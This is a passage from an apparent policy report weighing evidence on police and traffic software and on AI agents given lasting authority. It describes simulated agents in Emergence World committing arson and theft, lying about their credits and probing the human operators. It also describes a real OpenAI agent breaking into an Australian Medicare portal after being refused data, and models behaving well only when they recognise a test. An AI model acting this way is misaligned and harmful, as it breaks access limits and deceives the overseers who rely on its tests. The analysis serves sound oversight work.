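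Patrol software has changed faster than researchers have run new randomised trials, so a city that buys it today is relying on experiments with older versions, under other names, some more than a decade old. The accuracy figures from Los Angeles may not apply to current products, but the Philadelphia finding that a marked car matters more than a briefing probably still holds, because it concerns patrols rather than the software.

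### What an average leaves out

Even an excellent trial would settle only part of the question about authority. *Traffic-R1*'s model ran the signals for at most 15 weekday evenings. If all 15 had passed without a serious failure, the true failure rate could still plausibly be almost one evening in five. Averages also hide rare failures, because one blocked ambulance barely changes the mean queue over six weeks. Evidence about rare events has to come from the conflict monitor, the proofs and deliberate rehearsals.

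Policing trials can likewise miss unfair treatment. If a forecast helped police prevent ten burglaries in a month but also led them to stop 40 innocent people, a trial that counted only burglaries would show a success, even if all 40 stops were on one block. To account for the people stopped, the trial would have to compare stops as well as burglaries between the two groups.

Most of these results also don't show that the software can operate without a person's approval. When engineers review each plan before it starts, the trial measures the combined performance of the software and the engineers. If they reject one plan in 50 because it would have trapped traffic on a railway crossing, the results cover only the other 49. A city considering removing the approval step should first have its engineers log every plan they reject and what they think would have happened if it had run.

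Surtrac was the main system in these trials that acted without human approval, changing the traffic lights on its own. Its pilot is evidence for allowing that much autonomy at a junction where separate hardware enforces the limits. In the police trials, officers decided whom to stop, and in Shreveport they also largely decided whether to use the forecast.

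## Audits of policing systems already in use

Police forces that use crime forecasts, gunshot sensors or face-matching cameras create records every day, and outsiders who obtain them can look for errors without running an experiment. In these audits, forecasts have performed poorly, the results for gunshot sensors are disputed, and London's facial recognition has performed surprisingly well, at least on the errors that can be counted.

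### What an auditor can calculate

Suppose a gunshot detector sends the police 100 alerts in a month. Twenty of them concern real gunfire, and the detector misses five other shootings. Then 20% of its alerts are correct, and it misses 20% of shootings (five out of 25). An auditor can calculate either figure separately for different neighbourhoods or ethnic groups and compare the results.

An auditor can usually calculate the share of alerts that were correct from police records, provided that officers wrote down what they found. Calculating the share of events that the system missed requires a list of events from another source. Records of emergency calls and hospital admissions provide most of that list for shootings. No such list exists for facial recognition, so testers have to send volunteers past the camera.

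Comparing false alerts between groups also requires knowing how many people from each group passed the camera, which the police don't normally record. Audits of crime forecasts lack data on how much crime each district really has.

### Crime forecasts in Plainfield

In 2018 Geolitica, formerly PredPol, gave the police in Plainfield, New Jersey, about 80 forecasts a day. Each forecast named a type of crime, a shift of just over 11 hours and a square about 500 feet across. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) compares ten months of these forecasts with reported crimes.

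A patrol might prevent a crime that the software had forecast, making a good forecast look wrong. The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, therefore excluded the 129 forecasts for squares that officers had visited, leaving 23,631.

| Type of crime | Forecasts | Share that proved correct | Reported crimes | Crimes forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery or aggravated assault | 5,722 | 0.6% | 139 | 20 |
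| Burglary | 10,141 | 0.1% | 116 | 8 |

Across all the types of crime it tried to forecast, the software anticipated 34 of 336 reported crimes and missed the other 90%.

The Markup called the Plainfield forecasts "slightly better than blindly throwing darts at a map", which is too harsh. Plainfield covers about six square miles, so picking squares and shifts at random would have made about three of the 5,722 robbery and assault forecasts correct. In fact 32 were correct, more than ten times as many, though some overlapped and they matched only 20 crimes. The burglary forecasts beat chance by much less.

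An ordinary crime map might have done as well as the forecasts. The Markup cites a study of Seattle in which half of all reported crime happened on 4.5% of the city's blocks, so picking at random from those blocks would work 11 times better than picking at random from the whole city. Even a forecast ten times better than chance is of little use when the crime is rare. Officers would have had to watch 179 squares, each for a whole shift, for every correct forecast of a robbery or assault.

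Unreported crime doesn't explain the software's low success rate either. In one American government survey, 41% of victims of violent crime had told the police. If the software predicted unreported crimes as well as reported ones, counting them would raise its success rate for robbery and assault from 0.6% to about 1.4%.

Plainfield's figures may be worse than those a large city would get. Plainfield is small, and Geolitica had warned another customer, the police in Elgin, Illinois, that the software might not work well where there was little crime. The Markup asked 38 police departments for records of when officers visited the forecast squares, but only Plainfield supplied enough to use.

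In The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), Captain David Guarino of the Plainfield police says he doesn't believe the department used Geolitica's software often, "if at all", and that this is why it dropped the software. The first year had cost $20,500. Geolitica's website carried praise from a former Plainfield sergeant, who wrote that he trained more than 100 officers to patrol the squares the software marked. Geolitica did not respond to The Markup's findings.

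In effect, the forecasts had run in shadow mode, which is what made the comparison possible.

According to The Markup's data sheet for Plainfield, 75% of the city's public housing was in areas that the software targeted more than the median. Its earlier investigation of 38 places found that the software similarly targeted poor, Black and Latino neighbourhoods more heavily. These figures show which neighbourhoods would have received extra patrols, but not how far the forecasts differed from the actual pattern of crime.

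### Gunshots that nobody can confirm

SoundThinking sells ShotSpotter, a system that uses microphones on roofs and poles to detect gunfire. Software works out where a bang came from by comparing when it reached several microphones. A SoundThinking employee then listens to the recording and decides, usually within a minute, whether to alert the police.

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) covers 50,176 alerts over 17 months. One in six had no recorded outcome. Officers found evidence of a gun crime in response to 4,556 alerts, which is 9.1% of the total, or 10.9% of the 41,830 with a recorded outcome.

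New York's figures are similar but more detailed. According to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight*, police responded to 940 gunshot alerts in June 2023. They confirmed 122 as shootings (13%) and found that 47 were something else, such as firecrackers (5%). In the other 771 cases (82%), they couldn't tell. Officers spent about 427 hours that month on alerts they did not confirm as shootings.

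Brad Lander, then the comptroller, later spoke of false positives "nearly 87 percent of the time" in the New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025). His auditors' figures don't support that, because someone can fire a gun into the air and drive off, leaving nothing for officers to find. The true share of correct alerts could be between 13% and 95%, and further study of the same records would not narrow that range. The finding on hours spent is firmer, because officers lost that time whether or not someone had fired a gun.

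The alerts also affected people who had not fired a gun. In Chicago, 1,056 alerts led to at least one recorded street stop, and officers stopped 1,740 people. Officers found a gun in fewer than two of every ten stops. The inspector general's staff found that some officers cited the general frequency of alerts in an area when they wrote up a stop, even though no particular alert had sent them there. A false alert can therefore count against residents long after the patrol has left, much as recorded arrests do in the urn model of patrol software.

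### A contract that ignored false alerts

New York's contract required ShotSpotter to detect 90% of outdoor gunfire, and scored it like this:

score = alerts sent ÷ (alerts sent + shootings missed)

In January 2022 the company sent 102 alerts in Manhattan and missed 20 shootings, so it scored 102/122, or 84%, below its 90% target. If its reviewers had also sent alerts for 78 bangs from fireworks, those false alerts would have raised the score to 180/200, or 90%, and the company would have met the target.

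The formula counts every alert as a detected shooting, but it counts a missed shooting only if the police confirmed it. Counting only confirmed shootings in both cases gives a very different result. In the best month the auditors examined, officers confirmed 20% of alerts across the city. If that share held for Manhattan in January 2022, the system detected about 20 confirmed shootings and missed 20, a detection rate of 50%.

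Chicago's contract also required a 90% detection rate. Type Investigations (2024) and a partner newspaper compared alerts with the shootings and reckless gunfire on the city's public dashboard from January 2023 to August 2024. They used a generous test, counting any alert within half a mile and an hour of an incident as a match and excluding incidents indoors or in vehicles. The system detected about 78% of incidents, and 70% of those in which someone was hit. The police department's own spreadsheet showed no alert for 41% of the shootings in the covered area.

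SoundThinking replied that the reporters had used data selectively and had not followed the contract's criteria. It also pointed out that the Chicago police had never found the company in breach of contract, although the city had a financial reason to do so. This is some evidence in the company's favor, but a police department that scored the system by a formula like New York's would have been unlikely to find a breach.

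### Minutes and lives

The police and the company say the system should be judged by how quickly it gets help to victims. It seems to save some time. New York's auditors found that officers reached the scene 98 seconds sooner after an alert than after an emergency call about outdoor gunfire. The police replied that the gain is actually larger because callers hesitate before they dial. Piza (2024), in *Learning about ShotSpotter — and Gun Violence — from Chicago*, reports that alerts in Kansas City came a median of 93 seconds before the first call.

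The criminologist Eric Piza led a federally funded study of both cities that compared areas with sensors to similar areas without them. Officers stopped closer to the gunfire and recovered more guns in the areas with sensors. But the number of people shot did not fall in either city, and the police did not solve a larger share of gun crimes. SoundThinking's *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* lists Piza's work among six studies in the system's favour but mentions only his findings on speed, location and evidence. It also cites a study of Winston-Salem, North Carolina, that did report a drop in violence, with 24% fewer serious assaults and homicides.

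SoundThinking also relies on an estimate that only 12% of gunfire leads to an emergency call. If so, the sensors often provide the only report of a shooting. However, the estimate used ShotSpotter's own alerts as its count of gunfire. If many of those alerts were fireworks, which people would be unlikely to report as shootings, then 12% is too low. Among New York's 122 confirmed shootings, 73% prompted a call, but that figure is too high because a call was one of the ways to confirm a shooting.

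The strongest claim for the system comes from *Researchers* (2024), an op-ed by the University of Chicago Crime Lab. According to SoundThinking, the lab's analysts compared shootings on either side of the boundaries between police districts with and without sensors. The death rate among victims was about four percentage points lower where there were sensors, and the overall rate was 17%. Applied to the 2,124 shootings in the covered districts in 2023, that difference comes to 85 lives a year. The analysts estimated about a three-in-four chance that the system saves lives on this scale.

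Records that Type Investigations obtained make the estimate of 85 lives saved a year hard to believe. From December 2020 to May 2024, police gave first aid to 498 gunshot victims after an alert, about 142 a year. If the system saved 85 of those 142, 60% would have died without it. Somebody had also called 911 in all but 30 of the 498 cases, so most of the benefit would have to come from the alert arriving a minute or two before the call. Faster ambulances could have saved others, but WTTW News' *CPD Officers Responded Faster to 911 Calls on South, West Sides* (2026) notes that Chicago never used the alerts to send paramedics. Even a tenth of the estimate would still matter a great deal to a city.

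### After Chicago switched it off

After Chicago turned off its ShotSpotter gunshot sensors in September 2024, police responses to the most urgent calls became 4.2 minutes faster in the areas that had lost them, according to the UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter*. Rob Vargas, the sociologist who leads the project, told WTTW News that ShotSpotter had sent officers on "wild goose chases".

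SoundThinking's objections are mostly valid. Response times improved by about two minutes in the rest of the city too, so at most 2.2 minutes could be due to the shutdown. The analysis left out calls about gunshots. It also compared a spring and summer with an autumn and winter, a flaw that City Journal's *A Weak Justification for Dropping ShotSpotter* points out. In the company's tally, responses in areas with sensors were slower than elsewhere in early summer and faster in winter, and almost nothing changed in the month of the shutdown. The company calls this a seasonal pattern, but one year of data isn't enough to distinguish a seasonal pattern from a delayed effect of the shutdown.

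The recorded times are uncertain. Piza told South Side Weekly that officers in other cities often log their arrival before they reach a shooting so they can give the scene their full attention.

Vargas also found that homicides in the affected neighbourhoods fell by more than 32%. Homicides were falling in many American cities at the time, so this doesn't show that removing the sensors helped, but it is decent evidence against the disaster some city council members had predicted.

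### When the target is rare

Facial recognition looks for people who are much rarer than gunshots in a violent district, and this has a large effect on how many alerts are wrong. Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera and ten of them are on the watchlist. The software finds nine of the ten. It also wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the others:

wrong alerts = 99,990 × 1/1,000 ≈ 100

correct alerts = 9

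share of alerts that are wrong = 100/109 ≈ 92%

The seller could truthfully say the software is right about 99.9% of the people who aren't on the list, but an officer who acts on an alert will usually stop the wrong person. If the software wrongly flags only one in 10,000, ten of the 19 alerts are still wrong. If nobody on the list passes by, every alert is wrong, however accurate the software is. The same arithmetic applies to Hong Kong's SmartView.

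Police can reduce false alerts by raising the threshold, which is the similarity score that two faces need before the software reports a match. A higher threshold also discards some correct matches, such as those of people who have aged or turned their heads. These invented figures for the same crowd show the usual pattern:

| Threshold | Wanted people found | Wanted people missed | Wrong alerts | Share of alerts that are wrong |
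|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9 | 1 | 100 | 92% |
| Medium | 7 | 3 | 10 | 59% |
| High | 4 | 6 | 1 | 20% |

The police can count every outcome except the people the cameras miss. Since only wrong alerts cause complaints, a force that worries about its reputation has good reason to set the alert threshold high. A high threshold also protects innocent people, but it means that a very low number of false alerts doesn't prove that the cameras find most of the people the police are looking for.

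### London's cameras

London's Metropolitan Police publishes more about its live facial recognition than most forces. The watchlist has about 17,000 people, mainly from custody photographs, according to The Straits Times' *On London’s streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty*. In the year to September 2025, the cameras scanned more than three million faces and produced ten false alerts, or about one for every 300,000 faces scanned.

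The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that in the same year the cameras led to 962 arrests, more than a quarter of them of people involved in violence against women and girls. At least 962 alerts were therefore correct and ten were wrong, an error share of at most about 1%. At London's rate, most alerts in the example above would also be correct, with about 27 correct alerts for each wrong one.

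These results are much better than critics of the technology once expected. Lindsey Chiswick, who leads the Met's work on facial recognition, also gave the example of a convicted paedophile who is now back in prison after the cameras picked him out walking hand in hand with an eight-year-old girl.

However, correct alerts can also identify people who aren't dangerous fugitives. During one operation in Victoria, in central London, officers stopped a man, asked him a few questions and let him go. The police later said he was on the list because of court restrictions, not an arrest warrant. Big Brother Watch (2025), a group that campaigns against the cameras, says most of the people flagged that year were not wanted for arrest.

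The Met counts its own errors, so its figures are not an audit in the strict sense. They also vary a little, though the difference hardly matters at this scale. Sir Mark Rowley, the commissioner, reported 12 false alerts for "last year" in the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, perhaps because he meant the calendar year.

None of the ten false alerts led to an arrest. According to Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London*, officers didn't stop four of the people and spoke briefly to the other six. But a false match can cause more harm than a brief conversation. In 2024, police detained Shaun Thompson, a community worker, after a false match, and he later lost a court challenge.

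### Eight out of ten

Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black. BBC News' *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* quotes the Met's response that the sample was very small and the imbalances were not statistically significant.

Ten cases can be enough to reveal a large imbalance, though. About 14% of Londoners are Black, but the cameras often stand in districts with a higher share. If 40% of the people who passed them were Black, and every passer-by had the same chance of a false alert, eight or more of the ten would be Black only about one time in 80. The result would be unremarkable only if about half of the passers-by were Black. Since the police don't record the ethnicity of everyone who walks past, the Met's claim depends on an estimate, which the force should publish.

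The makeup of the watchlist might also be a cause. A passer-by is more likely to trigger a false match if the watchlist contains many faces that resemble hers. If Black people are overrepresented in custody photographs, Black passers-by will face more false alerts even from software that compares all faces equally well.

Independent tests can separate these causes because the testers know who is on the list. Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the Met's software with volunteers and published the results in 2023. At one common threshold, with 10,000 faces on the watchlist, the software found 89% of the volunteers it should have found and wrongly flagged about one person in 6,000. At lower thresholds, it wrongly flagged Black people significantly more often than others. The Met says the study found no statistically significant bias, but Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests,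 crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* notes that others dispute this. At a high threshold, a test of ordinary size produces so few false matches that testers could easily miss a real difference.

A rate of one false alert per 6,000 faces would have produced about 500 false alerts among three million faces, but the Met recorded ten. A higher match threshold on the street than in the test would explain much of the gap. If so, the cameras probably miss more than the 11% of wanted people missed in the test, and the Met's records can't show how many more.

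A trial by London's railway police shows that a low false-alert rate is weak evidence of usefulness. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that the police spent £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces, with one false match and no arrests directly from facial recognition. Their false-alert rate was even lower than the Met's. At the Met's ratio of arrests to faces scanned, they would have made about 160 arrests.

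### Who obtained the records, and what changed

| System | Who obtained the records, and how | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts in Plainfield | The Markup found the forecasts on an unprotected server and requested the police records under public-records law | The police had already dropped the software |
| Gunshot alerts in Chicago | Chicago Office of Inspector General analysed dispatch and stop records as the city's own watchdog | The city kept the system for three more years |
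| Missed shootings in Chicago | Type Investigations used a public dashboard and a records request | The city had switched the sensors off two weeks earlier |
| Gunshot alerts in New York | New York City Comptroller examined police data under the city charter | The police refused to delay renewal for a fuller evaluation |
| Facial recognition in London | The police published their own figures | The police expanded its use |

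Bad findings rarely ended a contract by themselves. Brandon Johnson promised to cancel ShotSpotter when he ran for mayor of Chicago, and the city council twice voted to reverse the cancellation. Piza presented his results to city officials shortly before the cancellation but doesn't know whether they made any difference. The city has since looked for a replacement that is 95% accurate, and by May 2026 it had negotiated for nearly 19 months without reaching a contract. In New York, Lander sent the renewal back in February 2025 because the company had tried to add an extra year. He said the audit was not a factor.

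London's police have reported favourable figures on live facial recognition while rapidly expanding its use. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports a plan to put cameras on lampposts and similar fixtures in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, after a six-month pilot in Croydon.

Access to the records also depended heavily on luck. The Markup could check Geolitica's forecasts only because someone had left them on an open server, and only because one department out of 38 kept usable patrol logs and released them. A city could instead require in the contract that the supplier give an outside auditor every alert and forecast, and that officers record the outcome of each.

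### Crimes that may not have happened

Even complete records of alerts and outcomes can't show how many crimes a system deterred. Yet in January 2026 the Met credited facial recognition with a part in London's record-low murder rate, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. The Met also says crime in the Croydon area fell by 10.5% during the pilot, compared with the same months a year earlier.

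The Croydon cameras scanned 470,000 faces and led to 173 arrests, with one false alert. But the police switched them on for only 24 operations. At the reported rate of one arrest every 35 minutes, the cameras ran for about 100 hours in six months, or a little over 2% of the time. They could still have reduced crime if the people arrested were prolific offenders, or if others stayed away because they didn't know when the cameras were on. Crime could also have fallen because of ordinary policing, or moved a few streets away. Computer Weekly's *Met claims success for permanent facial recognition in Croydon* gives a police figure of 12% for the fall in crime halfway through the pilot, and neither figure comes with a comparison area.

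Recorded crime is also an imperfect measure of deterrence, because reporting depends on trust in the police. If the cameras reduced that trust, people would report fewer crimes, and the drop would look like deterrence.

The British government has promised to pay for 40 more facial recognition vans for town centres in England and Wales. It could find out within a year or two whether the vans prevent much crime if it chose at random which towns got them first, then asked residents of those towns and of the towns still waiting what crimes they had suffered.

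## Tests of AI agents given long-running authority

Before a city switches on a signal controller or a crime forecasting system, engineers can write down every kind of output it has. The controller chooses among perhaps eight sets of green lights, and the forecast is a ranked list of places. Engineers can't do this for an AI agent, because a language model works out the steps after the agent is given a task. Whoever gives the agent an email account has in effect approved any email it could write. If an official told it to keep the ring road clear during a marathon, it could retime some signals, email the organisers, order a tow truck, look up a car owner's phone number, or write a program that does all of these faster.

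An AI agent with long-running authority is harder to test because it keeps notes and acts on them later. A mistaken note from Monday can affect a decision on Friday, but most tests of agents last minutes or hours.

### Emergence World

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that ran for about two weeks. The researchers built five copies of a simulated town, each with ten agents and more than 40 places, including a library, a town hall and a police station. Each agent had a name, a role such as risk researcher or conflict mediator, a lasting memory and more than 120 tools, which it could use to move around, write, pay, vote, punch another agent, steal or set fire to a building. In four of the towns, a single model ran all ten agents, with a different model in each town. A mixture of the four models ran the fifth. The researchers kept everything else the same.

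Each agent lost energy constantly and "died" if it ran out. Recharging cost credits, which agents earned mainly by winning grants that the others voted on. Agents could also propose laws, which passed with 70% support. A law could change the constitution, move credits, or create or delete an agent.

| Model behind the agents | Crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0 | 10 |
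| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 683 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (xAI) | 183 | 0, after about four days |
| GPT-5-mini (OpenAI) | 2 | 0, within seven days |
| All four mixed | 352 | 3 |

These crime totals, which the press repeated, come from Emergence AI's announcement, *EMERGENCE WORLD*. The paper supports the general pattern but not every number. Its breakdown for the mixed town adds up to 237 violations, not 352. One part of the paper attributes 28 fires to an agent called Flora, and another attributes 56 to the same agent.

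The Gemini and Grok towns had different crime totals but similar daily rates, at about 46 crimes a day. The Gemini agents kept up that rate for 15 days, and the Grok agents for four days, until they were all dead. The GPT-5-mini town had few crimes because its agents hardly did anything. Violations made up 0.4% of their actions, according to the paper, so two crimes would imply about 500 actions, or seven per agent per day.

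Much of the coverage overstated the models' role. In the Fortune article *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, Angelo (2026) described each simulation as "controlled by a different model", and Gizmodo described the models as "in charge". An AI-generated entry in the OECD's international incident database, *Grok AI Causes Total Societal Collapse in Simulation* (2026), said that Gemini maintained order, although its simulation had 683 crimes.

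The towns' only inhabitants were AI agents, which made laws only for one another. None of the ten roles was police officer or traffic engineer. A separate administrator, also a language model, carried out the laws that passed. The experiment is therefore evidence of how agents treat each other when nobody supervises them, but much weaker evidence of how an agent would govern people.

### What counted as a crime

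Akkil and colleagues counted only completed punches, thefts and arson. The simulation logged every use of a tool, so it had a complete record of these offences, which no police force has.

Lies were harder to count, so the researchers had another model search all 70,489 logged actions for deception, then checked what it flagged against the towns' records. The Claude town had no crimes but the most confirmed lies, with 18. Typically, an agent told several others that it had no credits and would shut down unless someone sent it one, when the ledger showed that it still had some.

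That ranking is uncertain. A false claim sent to five agents counts as five lies, and all 29 flagged messages in the Claude town came from about six episodes. Eleven of those messages were part of declared experiments in deception, which leaves 18. In the mixed town, the researchers confirmed 12 lies and couldn't check nine more claims, so the true number there could be higher than 18. But the Claude town clearly wasn't as well behaved as its crime count suggests.

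The first flagged lie in the Claude town came on the tenth calendar day. A nine-day trial there would have found no crimes or lies. Akkil and colleagues argue that the towns' eventual outcomes were visible within the first week, which may be true of violence but not of deception.

The instructions also encouraged conflict. They told the conflict mediator to "manufacture productive conflict" and the intelligence specialist to take what it could. Every agent's instructions listed punching among the ways to gain influence, then added that physical violence was criminal. An agent that punched another may have been following one part of its instructions while violating another. The instructions can't explain the differences between the towns, since they were the same in every town, but they may explain why some towns had so much crime. A city would presumably write better instructions, and it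 wouldn't give its agents a tool for arson, as this test did.

### A 98% approval rate

The Claude agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98% were in favour, even though agents had been instructed not to vote for everything. Emergence AI calls this a "rubber-stamp dynamic". The Claude agents added 32 articles to their constitution.

The voting rules may partly explain it. The proposer's own vote counted automatically, so a proposal passed as soon as six of the other nine agents supported it. The average proposal received 5.7 votes. If voting ended at the sixth vote in favour, up to three agents could have opposed a law without voting. The 98% therefore doesn't prove that nearly all the agents agreed.

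A more serious problem with treating the votes as a safeguard is that the agents may all make the same mistake. Suppose each agent has a 30% chance of mistakenly supporting a harmful law. If nine agents judge independently, six or more will support it only about one time in 40. If they are copies of one model and all make the same mistake, the law will pass 30% of the time. Ten copies of a model voting on a patrol plan could therefore give a city much less protection than ten people who disagree with one another, even if each copy is more accurate than each person.

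### One reported run per town

Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration "several times" but don't give the exact number. They report one representative run and say the overall pattern was consistent across runs, though the numbers varied. The ten agents in a town influence one another, so the effective sample size is the number of towns, not the number of agents. If five Claude towns had all been free of crime, the true share of such towns with crime could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence.

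The researchers make no statistical claims about which model is best. They say they chose cheaper models because running ten agents for two weeks cost a lot. The companies' best models might have behaved differently, and all four companies have since released newer models. The results are therefore a poor basis for choosing a supplier today.

Emergence AI, a start-up that makes AI for businesses, also stands to gain if customers decide that a model's own training isn't enough for safety. Its announcement concludes that autonomous systems need "formally verified safety architectures". The experiment didn't test that conclusion, though it may well be right. No town had such an architecture to compare with the others, and the designers deliberately left the tools for punching, theft and arson available to see who would use them.

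### The same models in mixed company

In the mixed town, Claude and GPT-5-mini each ran two agents, and Grok and Gemini each ran three. The table shows the share of each model's actions that broke the rules.

| Model | In its own town | In the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

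Emergence AI stresses that Claude agents were peaceful among themselves but turned to intimidation and theft when placed with agents running on other models. The evidence is one Claude agent, Kade, in a conflict with Flora, an agent running on Gemini. Flora had burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice. Kade then threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. Those were Kade's only violations in 4,122 actions, and the other Claude agent had none. This looks more like retaliation than like an agent learning bad behaviour from those around it.

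Grok's behaviour changed much more, and for the better. In its own town, agents that were punched immediately punched back, and within 90 minutes the agents had moved on to threats and theft. Neighbours that didn't hit back could have prevented this kind of escalation.

However, the comparison changes the Grok agents' roles as well as the models around them. In the mixed town, Gemini ran the conflict mediator and the resource strategist, whose instructions suggested destabilising rivals. The Grok figure therefore covers only three roles in the mixed town, but all ten in Grok's own town. A better test would compare the same three roles in both towns over many runs.

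Crime in the mixed town eventually levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have developed some restraint. But according to the company's announcement, seven of the ten agents died around then, which is a simpler explanation.

Despite these weaknesses, the basic warning is sound. If a city buys a traffic agent from one company and a dispatch agent from another, testing each one separately can't show what happens when they respond to each other's messages.

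### The Medicare portal

In 2026 agents also exceeded their authority on real computer systems. In the clearest case, OpenAI had an agent research public spending on medicine as an internal test. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

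ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the non-public material included aggregate statistics and internal file names. The portal held no individual patients' data. In September, TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* listed three other agencies that might have been affected, including the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, though nobody had confirmed that any of them were.

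It took much longer for the news to reach anyone who could respond:

| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent entered the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff noticed the email | 84 |
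| 15 September | They confirmed the weakness in the portal | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office found out | 92 |

OpenAI had sent the email to an inbox for security reports from the public. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the delay and the choice of inbox. He also said investigators would examine why the government's own systems had not detected the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

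OpenAI notified the agency 29 days after recording the breach. Services Australia has often been slower. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* cites an audit which found that the agency reported 117 of 165 data breaches to the privacy regulator at least 50 days after learning of them. The longest part of OpenAI's delay was the 54 days in which neither the agent's developer nor the portal's owner noticed the intrusion. OpenAI discovered it only by going back through records of billions of agent runs.

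ITPro describes a string of such incidents at OpenAI and other AI companies, and adds that OpenAI had disclosed six more cases of unintended behaviour the week before the Medicare news. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July, the Australian Signals Directorate, a government cyber agency, urged care with agents, as GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* (2026) reports. An agent had been inside the Medicare portal more than five weeks before that warning, but the government didn't yet know.

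Neither the Medicare case nor the Hugging Face case shows how often agents misbehave this way. If the records covered billions of runs and included a few dozen serious incidents, the rate per run would be tiny. But an agent that runs all day can do harm even if it rarely misbehaves, and other incidents may have gone unnoticed.

### What the developers and the government did

OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend" while looking for answers. It attributed the delay between discovering the breach and notifying others to "validating and investigating the facts". Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* reports that the company apologised for the breach and its slow response. The company also gave the organisations involved technical information to help them fix possible weaknesses.

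Australia plans to require AI developers to report breaches quickly, under a new regulator that can impose penalties. Developers currently decide whether to report. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament they would welcome a legal duty to report, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The government doesn't expect to introduce the legislation until 2027.

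These steps would shorten the 29 days more than the 54 days. A company can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed, so a city would also need its own way to detect intrusions.

### When an agent recognises the test

Some models can recognise when someone is testing them. Their good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence of how they will behave in ordinary use, because they may act differently when they think the situation is real.

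The rule of three, which puts the highest plausible failure rate at about 3/n after n trials without a failure, can be adapted to show how much weaker. Suppose an agent recognises a share q of its tests and always behaves well in those. In the rest, and in ordinary use, it fails at a rate p. The tests then show failures at a rate of only (1 − q) × p. After 300 trials without a failure:

(1 − q) × p < 3/300 = 1%

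p < 1% ÷ (1 − q)

| Share of tests that the agent recognises | Highest plausible failure rate in ordinary use |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 90% | 10% |
| 99% | 100% |

In the last row, 300 perfect results provide no evidence. More trials help only if the agent fails to recognise some of them as tests, and the city will rarely know q.

Bad behaviour in a test can also mislead. The agents' instructions in Emergence World named the simulation and called it "an agent civilization". A model might treat arson there as part of a game, since burning a simulated library hurts nobody. Emergence AI also reports that one agent, Mira, began testing whether its billboard posts could influence the human operators, which would mean that at least one agent was acting for an audience.

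A city can make tests harder for the agent to recognise by building them from real past cases and mixing them into ordinary work. It can also monitor the agent in real use, which requires records that the agent can't edit. Limits on the agent's permissions don't depend on whether it recognises a test, but separate software or hardware has to enforce them. The Medicare agent got past such a limit, so somebody has to test the limits as well as the agent.

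### From a simulated town to a city

The crime rates in Emergence World's simulated towns can't be applied to a real city. Unlike the simulated agents, a traffic agent won't starve if it fails to win a grant or be told to manufacture conflict. It would also have a job and a supervisor, while the simulated towns had no overall goal.

One failure from the mixed town could easily happen in a real city. The agents passed a proposal to create a new member called Lux. The town hall's records listed the proposal as implemented, but Lux never appeared. The surviving agents spent several days preparing for Lux's arrival and published a welcome letter. A city's agent could also record work that nobody had done. Drivers would complain the same morning about a broken traffic light marked as repaired, but the victim of a burglary falsely marked as investigated might conclude that the police had found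 nothing.

The Medicare incident is more worrying for policing than for traffic. The agent failed to get data from one source and went to another without authority. Suppose a detective asks an agent where a suspect was on Saturday night, and the phone company won't release his location without a warrant. That refusal protects the suspect's rights, but an agent that treats it as an obstacle might find the same information in a hospital's parking records, and the suspect would probably never know. A traffic agent that gets around a refusal can also do damage, but the conflict monitor would still prevent conflicting green lights, and engineers would see any unusual queue.

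Having a person approve every step would prevent much of this but remove most of the reason for using an agent. If a city's agents took 10,000 actions a day and reviewing each one took a minute, the city would need about 21 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. Checking a random 1% would take less than two hours. But if four of the 10,000 actions were violations, close to the Claude agents' rate in the mixed town, the sample would include a violation on only about one day in 25.

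Sorting the actions by how they can affect people would be better. An agent could draft a signal plan or summarise a night's incident reports without approval for each step, as long as other controls limit what it can access. A named person should approve each request before the agent opens someone's records or sends officers to a door, and should have enough time to examine it. This is slower than the UAE's plan seems to intend, at least as originally worded, and it relies on officials reading what the agent sends them.

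## Experiments and surveys with officials and residents

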